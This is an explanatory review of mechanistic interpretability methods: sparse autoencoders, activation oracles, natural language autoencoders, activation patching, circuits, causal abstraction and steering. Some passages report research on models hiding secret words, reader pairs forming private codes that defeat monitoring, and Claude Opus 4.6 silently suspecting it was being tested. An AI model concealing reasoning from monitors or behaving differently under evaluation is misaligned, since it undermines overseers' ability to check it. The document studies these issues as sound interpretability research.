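Some entries, called dead features, stop activating on any input. Once an entry's weighted sum falls below zero for every input, the ReLU outputs zero and small changes to the weights make no difference, so training can't revive it. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead entries to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed badly.

The penalty causes shrinkage. For the sentence about Texas alone, an activation of $f$ gives a loss of $(1 - f)^2 + 0.1f$, which is lowest at $f = 0.95$. The autoencoder understates the concept's strength by 5% because this reduces the penalty by more than it increases the squared error.

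The TopK autoencoder, which researchers at OpenAI scaled up in 2024, drops the penalty on activation strength. It keeps the $k$ most active entries for each input and sets the others to zero, so no penalty shrinks the entries it keeps. But it allows as many active entries for a full stop as for a dense legal sentence. JumpReLU, from Google DeepMind in the same year, gives each entry its own learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. Its penalty counts active entries instead of adding up their strengths, which also removes the cause of shrinkage, and the number of active entries can vary from input to input.

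Splitting is less clearly a mistake. If a larger dictionary replaces a single Texas entry with separate entries for Texan cities, politics and food, each new entry fits its own sentences better than the single entry did.

Absorption is more dangerous for anyone using an entry as a detector. Suppose sentences about Dallas contain a Texas direction and a perpendicular Dallas direction, each at strength 1. Two entries, one for each direction, reconstruct them with a total activation of 2. One entry pointing halfway between the two directions needs only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if the Dallas entry covers both concepts and the Texas entry switches off. Someone reading the Texas entry's top examples would see that they were all about Texas and would not notice that the Dallas sentences were missing.

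TopK and JumpReLU don't solve this. If anything, counting active entries encourages absorption more, since absorption reduces the count from two to one. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues introduced for language models in 2025, was meant to fix splitting and absorption. It nests dictionaries so that, for example, the first 1,000 entries must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 4,000, then all 16,000. If Texas is among the first 1,000 and Dallas is not, the smallest dictionary has no Dallas entry, so the Texas entry has to respond to Dallas sentences. Two entries at the same level can still absorb each other, and requiring the early entries to reconstruct the activations on their own usually makes the full reconstruction somewhat less accurate.

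### Splitting the parameters

An autoencoder can report that a Texas direction is active at the final token, but it doesn't identify the parameters that put it there. Parameter decomposition starts from the parameters. It writes each matrix in the network as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, from the activations and writes another, $u_c$. Suppose a matrix stores two facts. One piece reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and the other reads "Paris" and writes "France". If the Dallas and Paris directions are perpendicular, the Paris piece contributes nothing when the sentence is about Dallas, so deleting it doesn't change the output.

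Stochastic parameter decomposition, a 2025 version from Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, searches for such pieces automatically. A small helper network estimates how much each piece matters on the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training multiplies each piece by a random number between its estimate and 1, and penalises any change in the model's output. A piece with an estimate of 1 therefore stays intact, while one with an estimate of 0 may be kept, shrunk by any amount or removed, and the output should stay the same in every case. A second penalty pushes the estimates towards 0, and a third keeps the sum of the pieces equal to the original matrix.

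The method outputs a list of pieces and, for each input, the ones the computation needs. It assumes that each input uses only a small part of the network, and that the mechanisms behind different behaviours combine by addition.

Many sets of pieces add up to the same matrix, though, so pieces with the right sum can still be the wrong division. The choice among them depends on the penalties and the training data. When a mechanism needs several pieces, perhaps in different layers, someone must also decide which pieces belong together. The 2025 demonstrations used toy networks where the researchers already knew what division to expect.

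### Readers that answer in English

The most powerful decoders answer natural-language questions about a model's activations. Pan and colleagues (2024) called this task LatentQA and fine-tuned a language model on example questions to perform it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such decoders on a wider mixture of tasks in *Activation Oracles*.

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. Its prompt contains a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, the researchers add one recorded activation vector to the residual stream after the copy's second layer, scaled to the same length as the vector already there. The oracle's training set of about a million examples includes questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no classification,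 and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activations.

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability technique, and it needed one question instead of a pipeline built for the task. Most of its answers were still wrong, though, and nothing in the fluent text showed which ones.

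Suppose an oracle receives the activations recorded at "Dallas" and answers "Texas" when asked which state the text concerns. The model may have represented Texas. But the activations might contain only "Dallas", and the oracle, itself a language model, could supply the state from its own training. It might also recover the nearby words from the activations and answer from those. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Or the oracle might guess from the question alone, since Texas is a fairly safe guess for an American state.

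In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) saw signs of several of these problems in their own oracles. Simply rewording a question moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. Some oracles trained heavily to reproduce text tried to write out the preceding tokens instead of answering the question. Another oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names when the query was about bypassing electronic locks.

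Secret-word models provide the best evidence against the text-inversion objection. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one reader to three fine-tuned versions of the same model, using identical text, and got three different answers, which the text alone can't explain. However, the reader may still have partly inferred the answers. If the activations represent night skies and tides, a capable reader can infer "moon" even if nothing in them stands for the word.

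### Checking a description by rebuilding the activations

Natural language autoencoders are meant to add a check by reconstructing a model's activations from a description of them. They work like sparse autoencoders, with an English description in place of the dictionary. One language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of activations $h$ into a few paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into activations $\hat{h}$. Training rewards both models for making $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$ small, so nobody has to supply correct descriptions.

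Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to prepare the two models first, because an untrained verbaliser wrote nonsense. They had Claude Opus 4.5 imagine and summarise what a model would be thinking about as it read each snippet of text, then trained both models on the summaries. The reconstructions explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation and 60–80% after the main training.

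A description can be false even when it allows a good reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and that this rate stayed roughly flat during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more worrying result from two versions of a reader for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, one prepared with ordinary summaries and the other with deliberately false ones. The two versions ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, but few of their claims fitted the text. During the main training, the share that did fell from 21% to 7.6% in the first version and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second.

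One explanation is that the two halves settle on a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) trained pairs in an artificial setting with known answers and found that they consistently came to depend on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French, and reconstruction barely got worse. That is good evidence against codes that depend on exact phrasing, but weaker evidence against codes that rely on false content, because a false claim, such as the name of the wrong Korean king, can survive all three changes.

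More training may not make the descriptions more informative. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that descriptions of silent mathematical reasoning became less informative after early training, even as reconstruction kept improving. Repeating the input can rebuild activations better than describing the reasoning does. Bazzani and Mossing improved accuracy by rewarding true claims near the end of training, but the descriptions became vague when they used this reward throughout.

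The descriptions can still turn up things nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied them to 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6. In 10 of these, more than 5% of transcripts had descriptions suggesting that the model suspected a test, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down such a suspicion. Because a suspicion can't be checked directly, the researchers rewrote prompts to look more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same. This result supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

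Bazzani and Mossing also found that Qwen3-8B could guess a writer's native language, or when a book was written, more accurately from the descriptions than from the text itself. The descriptions contain useful information, though the verbaliser may have inferred some of it. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the activations for questions like these.

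Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring tokens. They can't run the verbaliser on every token of a long transcript, because it generates about 500 tokens for each one it examines. Probes and sparse autoencoders take far less compute to run. A verbaliser can still be reused after small changes to the model it reads. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, reused verbalisers on lightly fine-tuned versions of four models, and reconstruction got noticeably worse only for the largest model.

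The table gives the evidence that each method provides before researchers run any further interventions.

| Method | Unit of analysis | Main assumption | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | One direction for a chosen property | A weighted sum can read the property, and the labels isolate it | Correlation with labels on new inputs |
| Logit lens | Residual stream at one layer and token | Middle layers use the same format as the last | Direct readout through the model's own unembedding |
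| Tuned lens | Residual stream at one layer and token | A learned correction recovers what the layer holds | Correlation with the final output |
| Jacobian lens | One direction per vocabulary token | Effects are consistent enough to average | Average effect of small changes on later outputs |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary entry | Activations are sums of a few directions | Reconstruction, plus labels based on examples |
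| Parameter decomposition | Piece of a parameter matrix | Each input needs few pieces, and the pieces add up | Effect on the output of shrinking or removing pieces |
| Activation oracle | One or more lists of activations, plus a question | Training on known answers carries over to unknown ones | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoder | One list of activations | Text that rebuilds the activations describes them | Reconstruction, plus claims that someone can check against the input |

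## How do methods that test cause and effect work?

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to intervene in the model. They developed many of their techniques for this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, using prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object.

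Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose this task for *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) because it uses ordinary English and has a simple solution, which is to predict the name that isn't repeated. They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if "Mary" scores higher than every other token, not just "John".

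### Ablation

The simplest test is to switch off a component and see whether the logit difference falls. Zero ablation does this by setting the component's output to zero. Suppose a head always writes either 4 or 6 along some direction, depending on the names, and later layers have adapted to receiving about 5. Zeroing the output removes the difference between 4 and 6, but it also removes the 5 that the later layers depend on. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to the names. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and suspected this was why.

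Mean ablation substitutes the average, 5, which keeps the constant part. The result depends on which sentences the researcher averages over. Every sentence in the indirect-object task repeats a name, so averaging over them would preserve the information that some name is repeated, which is useful for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They used a separate average for each sentence template to keep grammatical information the same.

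The head in this example never outputs 5, though. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt, which is 4 or 6. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer this method, citing an earlier argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations that could occur. A single resampled value may match the original, so researchers repeat the test over many prompts.

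### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations between runs on two prompts chosen to differ in one respect. A head might matter to the indirect-object task only because it detects that the text is in English. Ablating that head would damage the answer, but patching it between two English sentences would not. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations for this kind of reason.

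A basic experiment takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, where John gives the drink, and save the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, where Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones.

The researcher then asks how far the patch moved the logit difference back towards its clean value. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use the normalised score

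$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the clean logit difference is 3, the corrupted one is −1 and the patched one is 2, recovery is $(2 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.75$. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result.

Recovery can fall below 0 or above 1 because some components reduce the logit of the correct answer. Suppose the helpful heads contribute 4 to the logit difference in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, while a few opposing heads, which push down whichever name is correct, contribute −1 and +1. The totals are 3 and −1, as before. Patching only the helpful heads gives $4 + 1 = 5$, a recovery of 1.5. Patching only the opposing heads gives $-2 - 1 = -3$, a recovery of −0.5.

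Recovery can also be positive when a patch merely damages the model. If a patch breaks the model so badly that it gives both names the same score, the logit difference rises from −1 to 0 and recovery is 0.25, though the patch restored nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two names' scores separately. They still prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, because adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

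The direction of the patch also affects which components it finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the token "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together and promotes "Prize". The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Copying the neuron's clean output into the corrupted run restores the answer, but copying the head's clean output doesn't, because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Patching only in this direction would find the neuron and miss the head. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds both, because corrupting either one breaks the answer.

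If either of two heads can work alone, restoring one is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting just one changes nothing because the other still supplies it.

Patching also detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In the John and Mary example, both prompts repeat a name, so a head that detects that some name is repeated does the same thing in both runs and gets a score of zero. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in similar words with adding random noise to the embeddings of the key words. When they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the noise method produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping words. They suspect that noise partly breaks the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping words.

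### The indirect-object circuit

Ordinary patching changes everything that depends on a component, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that works through another head. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends to a chosen later component along paths that don't pass through other heads. They started at the output of GPT-2 small and worked backwards.

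Three heads, called name movers, directly raised the score for "Mary". They attend from the final token to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Wang and colleagues simulated each of these heads giving all its attention to a given name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) make the name movers attend less to "John". The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect that "John" has appeared before. Duplicate token heads detect this by attending from the second "John" to the first, and induction heads by attending from the second "John" to the token after the first. Together these heads list the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

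The full circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, and some do not fit this simple algorithm. Two negative name movers make the model less likely to predict the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedging helps the model avoid large penalties for confident mistakes. They also found eight backup heads. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backups started copying the name instead. One possible cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

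Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean-ablating all the other attention heads. The logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. By this measure alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it leaves out heads that affect the output.

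A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares their logit differences. Removing randomly chosen heads gave similar results in both. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something the model could use.

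Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this weakness without the circuit.

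Wang and colleagues left the MLPs untouched. Disabling every MLP after the first stopped the model from doing the task, so the 26 heads cannot be the whole mechanism. In GPT-2 medium, the next size up, some heads that directly affected the output did not attend to the two names, which suggests more complicated behaviour.

### Automating the search

Finding that circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated one part of it with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher first picks a task, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and the units to study. ACDC treats the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLPs as nodes and the connections between them as edges. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing one edge's activation at a time with its value from the corrupted prompt. If this moves the model's predictions away from the original ones by less than a chosen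 threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently.

In one test, ACDC searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. Those edges covered all five kinds of component in the circuit the researchers had described. Researchers still have to work out what each component does.

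The circuit ACDC finds depends on its threshold, with higher thresholds giving smaller circuits, and can also depend on the order in which it visits edges. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. It recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but did badly when it replaced them with corrupted activations, although zeros usually work worse in trained language models.

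Speed is another problem. Testing 32,000 edges separately on 100 prompts would take 3.2 million runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corrupted}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L$ is the metric, such as the logit difference, and $e$ is the activation on an edge. Each pair of prompts needs two ordinary forward passes and one backward pass, the procedure that computes slopes during training, so 100 pairs need 300 passes.

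Suppose an activation is 2 in the clean run and 5 in the corrupted run, and the logit difference initially falls by 0.5 for each unit the activation rises above 2. Extrapolating that rate to 5 gives an estimated fall of 1.5. If the logit difference stops falling once the activation reaches 3, the true fall is 0.5.

Such errors are common. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. Even so, picking edges by their estimates reproduced hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Finding a circuit only requires separating important edges from unimportant ones, so rough estimates may be enough. Syed and colleagues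 note that the hand-found circuits are also imperfect, and suggest using attribution patching to discard most edges and ACDC to check the rest.

Missing an important component is more serious than overestimating a minor one. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes of such misses. First, if a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, small changes have almost no effect and the slope is close to zero, even though the corrupted prompt might redirect the head completely. Second, a component's positive and negative effects can cancel out in the estimate. The paper addresses the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly, and the second by dropping random parts of the backward pass so that effects are less likely to cancel. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a variant that averages the slope at several points between the clean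 and corrupted inputs to follow the curve more closely.

Another group of methods trains a mask to identify which edges the model doesn't need. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find smaller circuits, but the results depend on chance and on settings such as the learning rate.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

A circuit shows which parts of a network matter but not what they compute. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, observe that in one sense researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because they have all its parameters, but they want a simpler algorithm that is still true to the network. To test an algorithm using causal abstraction, a researcher matches each of its variables to some part of the network, makes the same change to a variable and its matching part, and checks whether the outputs still agree.

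Two algorithms could solve the indirect-object task. The name algorithm stores the repeated name and outputs the other name. The position algorithm stores only whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, then outputs the name in the other position. Both give the right answer on every normal sentence in the task, so we can't tell from the model's ordinary behaviour which one it uses.

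Suppose a researcher thinks the output of the S-inhibition heads holds the stored name. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", but replaces that output with the heads' output on a second prompt. The researcher makes the same swap in each algorithm, so if the second prompt repeats "Mary", the stored name changes from "John" to "Mary".

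| Second prompt | Name algorithm predicts | Position algorithm predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | John |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | John |

Only the second swap distinguishes between the algorithms, because it changes the stored position from first to second but leaves the stored name unchanged, since both sentences repeat "John".

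Wang and colleagues ran similar tests on the duplicate token and induction heads, which feed into the S-inhibition heads. Copying these heads' outputs from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Copying them from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. So these heads mainly pass on the repeated name's position. The S-inhibition heads also pass on some information about which name it was, so neither algorithm is a complete description.

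Researchers summarise the results of many such swaps with interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an accuracy of 100% means the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. With large language models, researchers generally aim for an approximate abstraction.

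A high accuracy can be misleading if many of the swaps should leave the output unchanged. For the second prompt in the table, the name algorithm predicts no change, so a group of activations that had no effect on the output would pass. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by focusing on pairs of inputs for which the swap changes the output.

A variable can also match directions spread over many neurons, rather than a whole head or neuron. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced a way to search for such directions. This suits networks with polysemantic neurons, but a freer search is also more likely to find an accidental match.

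Causal scrubbing tests a proposed explanation by swapping activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checking whether the model's behaviour stays the same. For instance, if the heads store only the position, swapping their outputs between sentences with different names in the same positions should not change the behaviour.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

All these tests need someone to choose which parts to change. Attention heads and MLPs are large parts, and an MLP does many unrelated things on different inputs. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a layer of features that people can inspect:

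$$\hat{y} = W_d\,\text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e) + b_d$$

A transcoder looks like a sparse autoencoder, but $x$ is what goes into the MLP and $\hat{y}$ is an estimate of what comes out. Training minimises the error in $\hat{y}$ plus a penalty for having many active features. An autoencoder on the MLP's output might find a Texas feature, but the computation behind it would still run through thousands of neurons. In a transcoder, the Texas feature has its own list of input weights, so a researcher can trace what activates it.

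In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built attribution graphs from cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a substitute model that keeps the original attention heads. Lindsey and colleagues used this method for the Dallas diagram.

The features don't reproduce the MLPs perfectly, and small errors accumulate over the layers. For each prompt, the researchers therefore calculate the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's estimates, and add it back as a constant called an error term. This correction guarantees that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features are right.

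The researchers also fix the attention weights, and the factors used for rescaling, at their values from the original run. With these fixed, one active feature affects another's input only through multiplication and addition. Barez and colleagues give the strength of the connection from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, which in simplified notation is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} v_t^{\top} J_\ell\, u_s^{\ell}$$

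Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $u_s^{\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $v_t$ is the direction the target reads. The table of derivatives $J_\ell$ measures how a change written at layer $\ell$, carried by the residual stream and the attention heads, affects the residual stream where the target reads it. The sum includes only the source's direct influence on the target, since influence through a third feature appears as two separate connections.

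Suppose a Texas feature receives an input of 5, of which 3 comes from a Dallas feature, 1 from the token's embedding and 1 from error terms. One fifth of its input comes from something the transcoders failed to capture. The graph can't trace that fifth further back, because an error term is a constant with no inputs. A complete graph can have far too many connections to read, so researchers prune the weak ones and group similar features.

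An attribution graph for the indirect-object task could show the name movers carrying "Mary" to the final token. But because the graph holds the attention weights fixed, it would not explain why those heads attended to "Mary" and not "John". The S-inhibition heads work by changing those weights, so the graph would leave out a central step in the circuit.

Unlike patching, an attribution graph doesn't require a corrupted prompt, so it is useful for studying a single sentence. But the graph describes a substitute model, which matches the original model only as long as nothing is changed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested their graphs by intervening on the original model, for example by swapping Texas and California features.

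### Steering

The formula for steering is

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The direction might come from a probe, from a sparse autoencoder, or from subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates locating methods, which identify the components responsible for a behaviour, from steering methods, which manipulate components to change the output. Successful steering does not prove that the locating step was right.

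Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction, because later layers respond to whatever is in the residual stream, including things that never normally appear there. Suppose a later neuron makes the model write about Texas and computes $\text{ReLU}(a + c)$, where $a$ and $c$ measure the activations along two perpendicular directions. On ordinary text, $a$ rises when the topic is Texas and $c$ is always zero, so the model never uses the $c$ direction. But adding 3 along that direction has the same effect on the neuron as raising $a$ by 3, so steering along it still makes the model write about Texas.

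A steering direction halfway between the two would also work, because it overlaps with $a$. Large values of $\alpha$ make this problem worse, since adding enough of a direction that overlaps only slightly with $a$ can still have a strong effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda similarly point out that patching can find activations that are sufficient to restore a behaviour but not necessary for it. To find out whether the model normally uses a direction, a researcher can record the values along it on ordinary text and then hold them at their average. In the example, $c$ would always be zero, so holding it there would change nothing. Someone who only wants the model to write about Texas could still steer with $c$, but a monitor that used $c$ to detect Texas would miss every sentence about Texas.

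## Do different methods find the same thing in the same model?

Different methods often find different things in the same model. But it is hard to tell whether the findings conflict, because a researcher who trains a probe and one who draws an attribution graph may be asking different questions. The most informative experiments keep the question fixed by repeating one method on the same network with a trivial change, or by counting how many explanations pass the method's own test.

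When two methods give conflicting answers about the same model, one method may be faulty. For example, a patch might break the model and happen to raise the score. Both answers may also be true at different levels of detail, as when one diagram shows attention heads and another shows the features those heads carry. Or the test may be so weak that incompatible explanations all pass it.

### A network small enough to check everything

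Statisticians call a model identifiable when the data and the assumptions allow only one set of parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in the same sense. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

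Some researchers find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for the indirect-object task. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by running every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

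Other researchers start from an algorithm and search the network for it, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tested this approach with only two of the many ways to build XOR from simpler gates. They found 159 places in the network where one of the two algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and each algorithm fitted in at least one place.

One neuron can have several labels. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if the researcher treats 1 and above as "on", and AND if only 2 counts as "on". Both labels fit every activation. If the researcher could use labels other than logic gates, they could say that the neuron counts its active inputs, which is the right answer here, but the larger vocabulary would also add more candidate labels for other neurons.

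The totals overstate how many different explanations there are, because a circuit and the same circuit with one redundant connection count as two. The network may also contain real duplicates, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small, in which case two circuits could both be correct. But duplicates can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of labellings, because the neurons and activations are the same each time. Differences in level of description can't explain it either, since all the labels are logic gates. These labellings are the clearest evidence that some disagreement comes from weak tests.

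It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first route. But when they trained a network to compute several gates at once, the number fell, at least up to four gates. Language models are much larger than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but they also perform many more tasks, which would suggest fewer. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had only three neurons each, so this is a weak test of scale.

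In these experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest either requiring an explanation to pass several different kinds of test, or no longer requiring a unique explanation and accepting any that lets researchers predict and control the network well enough for a stated purpose.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

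A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers determined by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 entries, on the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same data in the same order for both.

The entries come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each entry with one in the other dictionary to make the average cosine similarity as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle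 of about 45 degrees.

Only 42% of entries were shared, and the figure was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched entries looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activations well from that description. Its partner in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second dictionary might never have learned that an entry like the first could exist.

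*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 96 TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of GPT-2. About 52% of entries reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% in at most 5%. This looks better than the earlier result, but the model, dictionary size and matching rule all differed, so it doesn't show that the earlier experiment understated how often entries reappear.

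In the follow-up, Gerasimov and colleagues found that deleting unstable entries did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's next-token predictions, even in a comparison where they deleted four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Unstable entries were also more likely to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Two dictionaries may therefore share most of what matters to the model's predictions even if many of their entries differ. But rare features are more likely to be unstable, so someone looking for a rare but dangerous feature could still find it in one dictionary and miss it in another.

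The individual unstable entries changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. This is like describing positions on the same map by how far they are north and east, or by how far they are northeast and northwest.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. They placed 20 of the features in a single plane and spread out the other 80. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

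The artificial data had a right answer, the 20 features that generated the activations, and the autoencoders missed it, so the dictionaries can't all be correct descriptions of the same plane. Reconstruction error and sparsity were enough to find the plane but not the directions inside it. If a language model uses particular directions within such a plane, those two criteria may not be enough to identify them. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable entry in a real model has this cause.

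A fault in training could also explain some of the instability. Paulo and Belrose attribute the instability to the shape of the loss function, which has many separate low points where training can settle. Longer training helped in both studies, but in GPT-2 the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of autoencoder makes a bigger difference. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The table gives their results at roughly 60 active entries per token.

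| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Entries that almost never reappear | Entries that almost always reappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

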